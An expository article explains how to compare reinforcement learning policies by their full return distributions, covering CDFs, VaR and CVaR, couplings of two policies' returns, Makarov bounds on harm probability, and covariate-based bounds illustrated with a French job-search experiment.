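# Comparing reinforcement learning policies by the distribution of their outcomes

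## Policies, returns and the curves that describe them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts, its environment produces a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many attempts a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects more reward. The rule the agent follows is its policy. Developers regularly have to choose between two policies, such as the one in service and a proposed replacement. The usual method is to run both many times and compare their average scores, but an average reduces all the outcomes to one number. The alternative is to plot each policy's full distribution of outcomes as a curve and see where the two curves differ.

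In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, or about one morning a week. Another makes a plainer breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, which is the average over all the ways a morning can go. Most owners would probably prefer the second policy, but comparing averages doesn't capture that preference.

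### From situations to returns

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward rule, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the interaction between agent and environment to three signals, which are actions, states and rewards. For the breakfast robot, a state might record the heat of the pan and how far the eggs have set, an action might be to turn down the gas, and the reward might come only when the plate reaches the table. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

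An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one morning's cooking. Its return, G, is the total reward along the way, possibly discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹R_H

for an episode of H steps. With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. A smaller γ makes late rewards count for less, and in tasks that never end it keeps the total finite as long as the rewards stay bounded.

The return G is random. The same policy in the same kitchen produces different returns on different mornings, because eggs vary, sensors make errors, and the policy may choose some actions at random. So a policy and an MDP together determine a distribution of returns, and the expected return is only the mean of that distribution.

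Most of the field's theory nevertheless concerns the mean, partly because the mean obeys a convenient recursion. The Bellman equation sets the expected return from a state equal to the expected next reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The whole distribution obeys a recursion too. If the next step brings reward r, the return from the current state is at most t exactly when the return from the next state is at most (t − r)/γ. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, credit a version for non-random rewards to Sobel in 1982. Morimura and co-workers took up the idea for reinforcement learning in 2010 with a recursion for cumulative probabilities, and Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, give one for the probability density. They were concerned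 with risk, because a high mean does not rule out a rare and very large loss. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the distribution deserves a central place even where nobody is trying to control risk, and supported the argument with a learning algorithm that achieved the best results of its day on a number of Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a major conceptual shift. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) later published a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

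### Reading the curves

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each number t the probability that the return is at most t:

F(t) = P(G ≤ t)

With the return on the horizontal axis, the graph of the CDF, F(t), rises from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right and never falls. The tail function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), gives the probability that the return exceeds t, and its graph is the CDF's flipped vertically. Since higher returns are better, a good policy has a low CDF and a high tail function.

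The height of the curve at t is the probability of a return at or below t. The probability of a return above a and no higher than b is F(b) − F(a). Safety requirements are often stated in terms of such probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Théate and Ernst (2022) aim for the highest mean return available while keeping the probability of a return at or below some minimum within a set threshold. On the graph, this condition limits the height of the CDF at that minimum.

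The quantile function, F⁻¹(u), works in the opposite direction from the CDF, taking a percentile level u and giving the return at that percentile. On the graph, this means starting at height u on the vertical axis, moving right to the curve, and dropping down to the return below. F⁻¹(u) is defined as the smallest t at which F(t) reaches u, because real CDFs can have jumps and flat stretches, and then no ordinary inverse exists. *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis, 2025) illustrates how a flat stretch of the CDF, where no outcomes fall, becomes a jump in the quantile function.

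The mean can also be read from the graph as the area between the CDF and the line at height 1 to the right of zero, minus the area under the CDF to the left of zero. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023) uses this formula. Equivalently, the mean is the average height of the quantile function as u runs from 0 to 1.

Now put two policies on the same axes, a baseline A and a candidate B. Provided both means are finite,

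mean of B − mean of A = ∫ (F_A(t) − F_B(t)) dt

with the integral running over all t. Gribkova and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and the proof is worth following because it explains the result. Pick one episode of A with return x and one of B with return y, and suppose y is larger. For every threshold t from x up to y, A's return is at most t and B's is not. Score a 1 for each policy whose return is at most t and a 0 otherwise. A's score minus B's score is then 1 along a stretch of length y − x and zero everywhere else, so the area under it is y − x. If y is smaller than x, the same happens with a minus sign. Averaging over episodes turns the scores into F_A and F_B, and turns y − x into the difference in means. It makes no difference to the answer which of A's episodes one pairs with which of B's.

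The difference in means is therefore the signed area between the two curves, wherever that area lies. An area among the lowest returns counts as much as an equal area among the highest, and areas of opposite sign cancel.

### A constant against a gamble

Suppose policy A returns 10 in every episode, while policy B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. B's mean return is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 20 = 10.4, which is 0.4 higher than A's, so B is better on the usual comparison of means.

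The CDF of A is a single step from 0 to 1 at a return of 10. The CDF of B jumps to 0.05 at −20, stays there until 12, and then jumps to 1. Between −20 and 10, B's curve is 0.05 above A's over a width of 30, which lowers B's mean by 1.5 relative to A's. Between 10 and 12, B's curve is 0.95 below A's over a width of 2, which raises B's mean by 1.9. B's mean is therefore 0.4 higher. The total area between the curves, ignoring sign, is 3.4, so most of it cancels in the difference in means. A policy that always returned 10.4 would also have a mean 0.4 higher than A's, but all of the area would lie between 10 and 10.4, and there would be no chance of a −20.

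Two quantities from finance describe the bad end of a distribution more directly. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, counting up from the lowest returns. At a level of 10%, the return is at or below the VaR in at least a tenth of episodes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst α share of outcomes, which equals the average height of the quantile function between 0 and α. A higher CVaR is better, as with the return itself, and its value depends on how bad those worst outcomes are.

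| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10.4 |
| Probability of a negative return | 0 | 0.05 |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | −20 |
| VaR at 10% | 10 | 12 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | −4 |

VaR at 10% favours B because crashes make up only half of B's worst tenth of returns, so the 10% quantile falls above them. VaR at 5% favours the other policy. CVaR at 10% averages B's whole worst tenth, half at −20 and half at 12, which gives −4.

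Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and Théate and Ernst both define CVaR as the mean return given that the return is no higher than VaR. For a smooth distribution, this equals the average of the worst α share of outcomes, but for B it does not. B's 10% VaR is 12 and no outcome exceeds 12, so the formula gives the plain mean of 10.4. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a formula that also works for distributions with jumps. It takes the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η minus 1/α times the average shortfall below η. For B, the best threshold is 12 and the average shortfall is 0.05 × 32 = 1.6, so CVaR is 12 − 1.6/0.1 = −4. Tasks in which an agent either succeeds or crashes produce returns concentrated at a few values, much like B's, so the choice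 of formula can matter in practice.

Whether the difference between −4 and 10 should outweigh the difference between 10.4 and 10 depends on how bad a return of −20 is for the person who bears it, which the curves don't show.

Finally, let D be B's return minus A's. Because A's return is constant, subtracting it shifts B's distribution ten units to the left, so D is +2 with probability 0.95 and −30 with probability 0.05. The average of D is 0.4, although no episode produces that value. The harm probability, the chance that D is below zero, is 5%. We can get all of this from the two return curves alone, whether or not the same random events affect both policies, but only because A's return never varies. If it did, we would also need to know which of A's outcomes goes with which of B's.

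### Where the randomness comes from

So far, B's 5% has been chance within an episode. The outcome varies even though the policy and environment are known. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it is the randomness a return distribution describes. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces it in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's own random choices. Bellemare and colleagues stated explicitly in 2017 that their distribution describes the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment.

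Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the environment, differs from the randomness of returns. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small MDP in which one transition probability is unknown. Each possible value of that probability yields its own return distribution, with its own mean. The spread of those means reflects epistemic uncertainty and shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, but the spread within each return distribution remains.

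A single curve may not show the distinction. Suppose an engineer thinks B's crash rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The forecast for the next episode is exactly the distribution above, 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. But B's true mean is either 11.36, which is better than A's, or 9.44, which is worse. Over a thousand episodes, the engineer should expect either about 20 crashes or about 80, and a count near 50 would be surprising. Testing is useful here because it can reveal which rate is correct, whereas an engineer who already knew the rate was 5% would learn nothing more about it from further tests.

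The third source is variation between training runs. Learning algorithms begin from random settings and learn from random experience, so the same code run twice produces two different policies. Chan and colleagues therefore measure spread and CVaR separately across training runs and across rollouts (repeated episodes) of one fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses the spread between runs to measure training reliability, and CVaR over each trained policy's rollouts to measure risk.

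Flageat and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and ran each resulting policy 256 times. On a simulated four-legged walker with noise added to its actions, the typical distance of a return from the policy's own median was 119.22 for soft actor-critic, a popular learning algorithm, and 0.87 for a method based on evolution strategies. These figures summarise the spread of individual policies' returns across seeds, and a policy with a small spread can still have uniformly poor returns.

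Mixing up the layers leads to wrong decisions. Suppose 19 out of 20 runs of an algorithm produce a policy that always returns 12, and the other run produces one that always returns −20. Pooling the episodes from all the runs gives exactly B's curve. But each of these policies has the same return in every episode, so an operator can test one for a single episode and discard it if it returns −20. Testing B would only confirm that it crashes in one episode out of twenty.

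## The difference between two policies as a random quantity

When both policies' returns vary, the difference D depends on which outcome of one policy is paired with which outcome of the other. A warehouse manager might compare B's return on a busy morning with A's on a quiet one, or compare the returns both policies would get on the same morning. Each policy's return distribution is the same in both comparisons, but the distribution of D can be very different.

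### Three objects that are easy to confuse

The difference of means is a single number, B's expected return minus A's.

The gap between the two return curves, F_A(t) − F_B(t), is the amount by which B lowers the probability of a return at or below t, compared with A. Statisticians who analyse experiments call such gaps "distributional treatment effects". *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2024) contrasts them with the average treatment effect, which measures only the difference in means.

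The difference curve is the CDF of D itself:

F_D(d) = P(B's return − A's return ≤ d)

Its horizontal axis measures the difference between returns, so zero means the returns are equal. The probability to the left of zero is the harm probability, and the probability to the right is the win probability. In *Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (2024), the corresponding object is the "distribution of the treatment effect", which gives the fraction of individuals whose effect falls below any chosen value.

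The two terms are so similar that Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar (2024) devote part of an appendix in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* to distinguishing them. A doctor can ask how the worst 10% of outcomes with a treatment compare with the worst 10% without it. This compares two outcome distributions, and the two groups will generally contain different patients. The doctor can also ask what the worst 10% of treatment effects are, which requires each patient's outcome both with and without the treatment. Quantiles raise the same problem. Athey and Imbens (2016) point out in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences.

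### Couplings

A coupling is a joint distribution of the two policies' returns that leaves each policy's own distribution unchanged. We can write it as a table with a row for each possible return of A and a column for each possible return of B, where each cell holds the probability that those two returns occur together. The row totals have to match A's distribution and the column totals have to match B's, but otherwise the cells can hold any probabilities. Unless one of the returns is constant, there are infinitely many couplings.

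The same idea works for continuous returns, where a function called a copula takes the place of the table. It combines the two separate CDFs into a joint one:

P(A's return ≤ x and B's return ≤ y) = C(F_A(x), F_B(y))

If the returns are independent, C(u, v) = uv. The same-rank coupling, which matches each percentile of A with the same percentile of B, has C(u, v) = min(u, v). The opposite-rank coupling matches A's best outcomes with B's worst and has C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). Every other copula lies between these last two, as Zhang and Richardson (2025) explain in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*.

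As before, the mean of D is the same however the returns are paired. In the table, it is the sum of b − a over all the cells, weighted by their probabilities, where a is the row's return and b is the column's. This sum depends only on the row and column totals, which are the same for every pairing.

This argument works for any quantity of the form f(a) + g(b), but it fails for most others. The square of the difference contains the product ab, whose average depends on the individual cells. Whether b is less than a can't be written as f(a) + g(b) either, so the probability of harm also depends on the coupling. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), additive quantities are the largest class whose averages can be computed from the two separate distributions alone.

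### Ten returns, four couplings

Suppose A returns each whole number from 0 to 9 with probability 0.1, and B returns each whole number from 1 to 10 with probability 0.1. The gap between the CDFs is 0.1 from 0 to 10, so the area between them is 1, which equals the difference in means. Every quantile of B is one higher than the same quantile of A, so the return curves make B look like A with a one-point bonus.

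Three of the couplings below give each return of A a single partner:

| A's return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's return, same-rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| B's return, opposite-rank | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B's return, shifted | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Under the independent coupling, all 100 pairs of returns are possible, each with probability 0.01. B does worse than A in 36 of them. The ten worst pairs have one difference of −8, two of −7, three of −6 and four of −5, so their average difference is −6.

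| | Same-rank | Independent | Opposite-rank | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harm probability | 0 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a tie | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Win probability | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of D | 0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CVaR of D at 10% | +1 | −6 | −8 | −1 |

The four difference curves differ in shape. The same-rank curve is a single step from 0 to 1 at a difference of +1. The opposite-rank curve rises in ten equal steps, two units apart, from −8 to 10. The independent curve covers the same range but is S-shaped, with its largest step at +1. The shifted curve jumps to 0.8 at −1, stays flat until 9, and jumps to 1 there.

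The shifted coupling has the highest harm probability, but the opposite-rank coupling has the most severe harm and so the worst CVaR. The mean difference must be +1 under either coupling, so the shifted coupling's frequent losses are offset by large gains. It matches B's two highest returns with A's two lowest, for two gains of 9, and the other eight pairs each lose 1. The opposite-rank coupling has only four losing pairs, but in one of them B returns 1 where A returns 9. The standard deviation doesn't settle which coupling is worse, since it is almost the same for the independent and shifted couplings, whose harm probabilities are 0.36 and 0.8.

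No coupling of these returns can push the harm probability above 0.8, because B always returns at least 1 and so can't do worse than A when A returns 0 or 1. (Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found general limits of this kind in 1982.)

Bell-shaped distributions can hide the distinction between frequent and severe harm. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) considers two normally distributed outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose correlation ρ is unknown. The CVaR of the difference at 10% is the difference in means minus 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). If the means differ by 1, this CVaR is +1 at a correlation of 1, about −1.5 at zero and −2.5 at −1. The probability of harm in the same three cases is 0, 24% and 31%. The frequency and severity of harm increase together here because the correlation alone determines the coupling. In the ten-value example, they can move in opposite directions.

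In the ten-value example, subtracting one quantile function from the other gives +1 at every level, which is the distribution of D only under the same-rank coupling. This coupling assumes what economists call rank invariance, meaning that each person would rank at the same percentile under either treatment. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) includes the standard result that the same-rank coupling minimizes the average squared difference. In the example, that average is 1, compared with 17 for the shifted coupling and 34 for the opposite-rank one. Reading quantile differences as effects on individual episodes therefore assumes the smallest average squared change that the two outcome distributions allow.

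### Which pairing a comparison means

The right coupling depends on what the two outcomes have in common. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) treat this as a matter of degree. Two possible worlds can share no information and have independent events, be fully synchronised, or fall somewhere in between.

If a company runs A at one warehouse and B at another, and nothing links the two, the independent coupling is appropriate. In the ten-value example, a randomly chosen day at B's warehouse would be worse than a randomly chosen day at A's with probability 0.36. But this probability is of little use for predicting what would happen if A's warehouse switched to B. The independence assumption could also easily fail, since a heatwave or a strike could affect both sites at once.

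In a simulator, an engineer can run A, reset everything, and run B with the same random numbers. The code then determines the coupling.

A patient who receives one treatment can't go back and receive the other, so we never observe both outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) give an example in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. A table that groups patients by whether they would recover with and without treatment has four cells. The recovery rates fix its row and column totals but leave one number free. Depending on that number, the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of patients and benefits between 28% and 49%. The share who benefit is always 28 percentage points larger than the share harmed. A larger trial would give more precise recovery rates, but it wouldn't reveal the missing number.

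Policies can also be paired by environment when the true environment is unknown. Suppose an engineer knows that the environment is one of two, but not which. Both policies will face the same one, so their expected returns should be compared within each environment. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the baseline earns 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. A policy that chooses between the alternatives by a coin flip earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which beats the baseline by 0.5 in both environments.

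A common safety test would nevertheless reject the candidate, because the test requires the candidate's worst return (1.5) to be at least as high as the baseline's best return (2). Even the baseline fails this test against itself, because its worst return is 1 and its best is 2. The test is flawed because it compares the candidate's return in one environment with the baseline's return in the other, when only one of the environments is real. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends the same-environment comparison to treatment decisions. Its most cautious rule keeps the baseline's decision for any group whose average treatment effect could be zero.

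### When the other outcome has a definite answer

Suppose a candidate policy succeeds in 30% of episodes and the baseline in 40%, and the candidate has just succeeded. These rates don't determine whether the baseline would have failed in the same circumstances. Beckers (2025) works through a problem of this form in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. In one model, no circumstances allow both policies to succeed, so the baseline would certainly have failed. In another, the baseline succeeds in all the circumstances where the candidate does, plus some others, so it would certainly have succeeded. Both models produce the same success rates, and further trials can't distinguish between them because each trial uses only one policy.

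In a deterministic system that we fully understand, the question has a definite answer, which we can find by holding all the background circumstances fixed, changing the policy, and working out what happens. A structural causal model makes this precise by specifying how each variable follows from its causes and from background factors. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines how such a model determines the joint distribution of outcomes under different policies.

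An MDP's transition probabilities don't specify what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) makes the same point about Bayesian networks, which also describe a system through conditional probabilities. So two engineers can agree on every number in an MDP and on both policies' return distributions, and still disagree about how often one policy would have done better than the other.

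Judea Pearl holds that an underlying deterministic model always exists, even if nobody knows it, so the answer is definite but may be impossible to find. Dawid and Senn object that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe entirely determines its future. They accept that both outcomes may be knowable in a fully understood mechanical system, but they regard such cases as very unusual. Ding takes a position between them in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). He agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution is metaphysical, since no data can refute a claim about it. But he thinks Dawid's criticism goes too far when applied to each outcome's separate distribution, because data can refute claims about those.

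As a compromise, Beckers proposes that if a model includes every relevant cause and still leaves something to chance, the outcomes under different actions should be independent. He argues that any other coupling would add a dependence that has no basis in reality. In the example above, the baseline would then have failed with probability 0.6, its ordinary failure rate. Two policies in an MDP that started in the same state would still have the same experience until their actions differed, after which chance would separate them.

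This approach needs a complete list of causes, which is hard to establish for a patient but much easier for a computer program. Beckers also regards the random-number generator inside a program as an implementation detail. Replaying a simulation with the same random numbers gives a repeatable answer, but if he is right, that answer may be a fact about the code rather than the task.

Even people who agree on the joint distribution may disagree about whether anyone suffers harm. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) compares a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" a player who would otherwise have lived with probability 5/42. Spinning the same gun again could change the player's fate. Now suppose two snakebite antidotes fail for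 1/6 and 1/7 of the population because of two unrelated genetic conditions. The probabilities are the same, but 5/42 of the population are now particular people whom the first antidote would save every time and the second never would.

A policy can fail at random or under particular conditions. If policy B crashes because of random sensor noise, the harm may fall on any warehouse that uses it. If it crashes whenever the floor is wet, the harm falls repeatedly on the same warehouses, and knowing which ones would help an operator decide where to use it.

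### Whether the pairing should affect the choice

Dawid and Senn argue that it should not. Choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate maximises the number of recoveries, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently must lead to fewer. They find it hard to see how that could be ethical. Athey and Imbens also generally prefer comparing the two separate distributions, except in settings such as legal cases, where the effect on an individual is what matters.

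In the roulette example, suppose a decision-maker counts each death caused by switching as twice as bad as a life saved is good. With a saved life counted as 0.5 and a caused death as −1, switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule the decision-maker keeps the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil call this result nonsensical and propose averaging over the spin of the cylinder before comparing the two options. The difference is then a higher chance of survival with the safer gun, so the decision-maker switches.

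Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a reasonable choice elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 6/7 would if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give extra weight to the harm that the state causes. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the objects of choice include both the actual outcome and the one that would have occurred otherwise. If the preferences cover only actual outcomes, they can violate the axioms.

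The proof shows that caring about the pairing can be coherent, but it doesn't show that everyone should care. Kallus's case for caring depends on who bears the outcomes. The argument for looking only at the two return curves treats the decision as one person's choice between two lotteries, but a policy change often affects many people, each with their own outcome. In the shifted coupling, a company that collects the total return from all ten episodes gains ten points by switching to B. If each episode belongs to a different customer, eight of the ten customers are worse off.

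## What two separate return curves reveal about their difference

A company that runs policy A in some episodes and policy B in others can learn each policy's return distribution as precisely as it likes, given enough episodes. But each episode gives a return from only one policy, so the company never sees both of the returns whose difference is D, however many episodes it runs this way.

A randomised trial has the same limit. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but each patient still has only one observed outcome. Melnychuk and colleagues illustrate this with two models of a case from a partly simulated dataset. One model pairs the treated and untreated outcomes in the same rank order, and the other pairs them in reverse. No trial could distinguish the two models, and the average effect is about 2.34 in both, but the distribution of the effect is very different.

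Separate runs are enough to calculate how often a random episode of B beats a different random episode of A. In the ten-value example, this probability is 0.55. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment*, warn against confusing it with the probability that the same individual does better with treatment than without it. The two curves give only a range for that second probability.

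### The Makarov bounds

We can find a lower bound on the probability that D is at most δ. For any number y, if B returns at most y and A returns at least y − δ in the same episode, then D is at most δ. B returns at most y in a share F_B(y) of episodes. For continuous returns, A returns less than y − δ in a share F_A(y − δ). Even if all of these low returns for A occur in episodes where B returns at most y, D is at most δ in at least a share F_B(y) − F_A(y − δ) of episodes. This holds for every y, so we can choose the y that gives the largest lower bound.

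The upper limit comes from the opposite case. If B returns more than y and A returns at most y − δ, then D is greater than δ. The same counting shows that this happens in at least a share F_A(y − δ) − F_B(y) of episodes. Together, the two arguments give

max( sup [F_B(y) − F_A(y − δ)], 0 ) ≤ P(D ≤ δ) ≤ 1 + min( inf [F_B(y) − F_A(y − δ)], 0 )

where sup and inf are the largest and smallest values over all y, or the limits they approach. These are the Makarov bounds, which answer a question first posed by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

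At δ = 0, we can read the bounds from a plot of the two CDFs. The harm probability is at least the largest vertical gap by which B's curve exceeds A's, and at most 1 minus the largest vertical gap by which A's curve exceeds B's.

If the curves coincide, both heights are zero and the harm probability can be almost anything from 0 to 1. Suppose both policies' returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B could return 0.001 less than A in 99.9% of episodes and make up the loss with large gains in the rest. The harm probability counts those tiny losses the same as large ones, so it helps to compute the bounds only for losses big enough to matter in practice. In this example, B can fall short of A by 0.5 or more in at most half of episodes.

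In practice, the curves are estimates. For randomised experiments, Ruiz and Madrid Padilla derive a margin of error for the estimated bounds that depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. The margin holds for all thresholds at once, so an analyst can look at several before choosing one.

### The ten-value example

In the ten-value example, returns are whole numbers and ties can occur. The upper bound of 0.9 at δ = 0 therefore limits the probability of harm or a tie. One coupling reaches it with no harm, by pairing A's 0 with B's 10 and tying the other nine pairs. Harm alone requires D to be −1 or lower, so the right threshold is δ = −1, where the upper bound is 0.8. The shifted coupling reaches that bound and the same-rank coupling has no harm, so the probability of harm can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

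| Threshold δ | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible P(D ≤ δ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest possible P(D ≤ δ) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median of D can be as low as −4 or as high as 5, even though every percentile of B is exactly one point above the same percentile of A.

The bounds are sharp at each threshold, meaning that some coupling reaches each limit or comes arbitrarily close to it. But different thresholds need different couplings. To make the harm probability 0.8, we pair A's two lowest returns with B's two highest and pair the rest in order. To make a loss of at least 4 as common as possible, we pair A's five lowest returns with B's five highest and again pair the rest in order.

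No single coupling produces every value in the row of highest values. A difference curve with those values would put probability 0.1 on each whole number from −8 to 1, for a mean of −3.5, but the mean of D is +1 under every coupling. The row of lowest values would give a mean of 5.5, which is also impossible. Treating either row as a real difference curve therefore leads to errors. For example, the row of highest values implies that the worst half of outcomes averages −6, but the lowest average any coupling can produce for that half is −4, under the opposite-rank coupling.

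The lowest values in the table depend on a correction by Zhang and Richardson. The argument for the lower bound excludes episodes in which A returns less than y − δ, but F_A(y − δ) also includes those in which A returns exactly y − δ. This makes no difference for continuous returns, but it makes the lower bound too low for distributions with atoms (single values that have positive probability). Replacing F_A(y − δ) with P(A's return < y − δ) fixes the problem. The upper bound is the same with either expression. Williamson and Downs published the uncorrected bounds in 1990, and Fan and Park brought them into the study of treatment effects in 2010.

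In the ten-value example, the older formula gives a lower bound of 0 at δ = 1, which would allow B to beat A by more than 1 in every episode. That is impossible when the mean difference is 1. Zhang and Richardson use a trial with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, in which 50% of patients would score 2 without treatment and 70% would score 0 with it. At least 20% of patients must be in both groups, so the treatment lowers their score from 2 to 0, but the older formula gives a minimum of 0. The correct range for the share of patients whose score falls by any amount is 40% to 70%, while the older formula's range starts at 20%.

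Assuming a particular kind of joint distribution can make the range look narrower than it is. In Kallus's example with two normal outcomes, a trial identifies the mean effect, but its data fit every correlation from −1 to 1. If the two means are equal, the data look the same as for a treatment that affects no one, yet the CVaR of D at 10% could be anything from 0 to −3.5. Even this range assumes jointly normal outcomes. When the means differ by 1, that assumption limits the probability of harm to 31%, whereas the Makarov bounds allow up to 62%.

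### What covariates add

Covariates are facts known before the policy acts, such as whether a warehouse expects a busy day. Suppose half of all days are busy. Policy A returns 0 to 4 on busy days and 5 to 9 on quiet days, while policy B returns 1 to 5 on busy days and 6 to 10 on quiet days, with each whole number in a range equally likely. Bounding the harm probability separately for busy and quiet days lowers its maximum from 0.8 to 0.6.

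Now suppose B does well on busy days, returning 6 to 10, and badly on quiet days, returning 1 to 5. The overall return curves haven't changed, but B never loses on a busy day and loses on at least 80% of quiet days. The harm probability is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5. If the company pooled all its days, it would know only that the probability was between 0 and 0.8.

Bounding within groups and then averaging never makes the range wider. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) prove this with Jensen's inequality in *Path-specific harm decomposition*. The largest gap between two averaged curves can't exceed the average of the largest gaps within the groups, because each group's largest gap can occur at a different return.

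For outcomes that are simply success or failure, Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the harm probability the "fraction negatively affected". Let p_A and p_B be the two policies' success rates among individuals with the same covariates. Within that group, the harmed share lies between

max(p_A − p_B, 0) and min(p_A, 1 − p_B)

The upper limit holds because a harmed individual must succeed under A and fail under B. Averaging each limit over the groups gives the sharp bounds for the whole population.

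If half of a website's users click under each version of a page, switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make every clicker stop and every non-clicker start. The share of users harmed could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Kallus simulates such a population and makes the covariates steadily more predictive, until the range shrinks to a single value of 25%. He also proves that this happens only if, for practically every kind of individual, at least one of the two outcomes is certain.

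The lower bound is zero in any group that does at least as well with B on average, so it can prove harm only where comparing group averages would already show that B is worse. The upper bound also depends on how often each policy succeeds, which the difference in averages doesn't show.

### Average effects and the French job-search study

Covariates also give an upper bound on the CVaR of D. Let τ be the average difference between the policies among individuals with the same covariates. Kallus proves in *Treatment Effect Risk* that the CVaR of D is no higher than the CVaR of τ at the same level. At the 10% level, the CVaR of D is the average difference among the worst-affected 10% of individuals. The CVaR of τ is the average among the worst-affected 10% we can identify from covariates alone, which can't be lower than the average among the worst-affected 10% overall.

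A lower bound on the CVaR of D requires an assumption about how much individual differences vary within groups. If no individual's difference falls more than b below the group average, the CVaR of D is at least the CVaR of τ minus b. Without such an assumption, individual losses could be arbitrarily large while the group averages stayed the same.

Kallus applies the method to a large randomised experiment with unemployed people in France, in which Behaghel and colleagues compared standard job-search services with intensive counselling from either a public agency or private ones. Kallus asks what would happen if the government replaced the private counselling with the public programme, judging success by whether people found work within six months. The average effect is a gain of 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. A policymaker might well accept this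 change if it also saved money.

To look for groups who would do worse, he predicts each person's effect from covariates such as age, education, work experience, salary target and region. He finds, at 90% confidence, that the average effect is negative in a group that makes up 56% of the population. That group also includes people whom the change helps or doesn't affect, so the finding doesn't mean that the change harms 56% of people. If the average effect across the whole population is positive, more people must gain than lose, so fewer than half can be worse off.

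The result depends heavily on the covariates. With only four (age, leaving high school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), the analysis detects no significant risk. Errors in predicting the effects are less of a concern for the finding of harm, because on average they lead the method to understate it. If the predictions pick out the wrong people as the worst affected, those people's average effect will be no lower than that of the true worst group.

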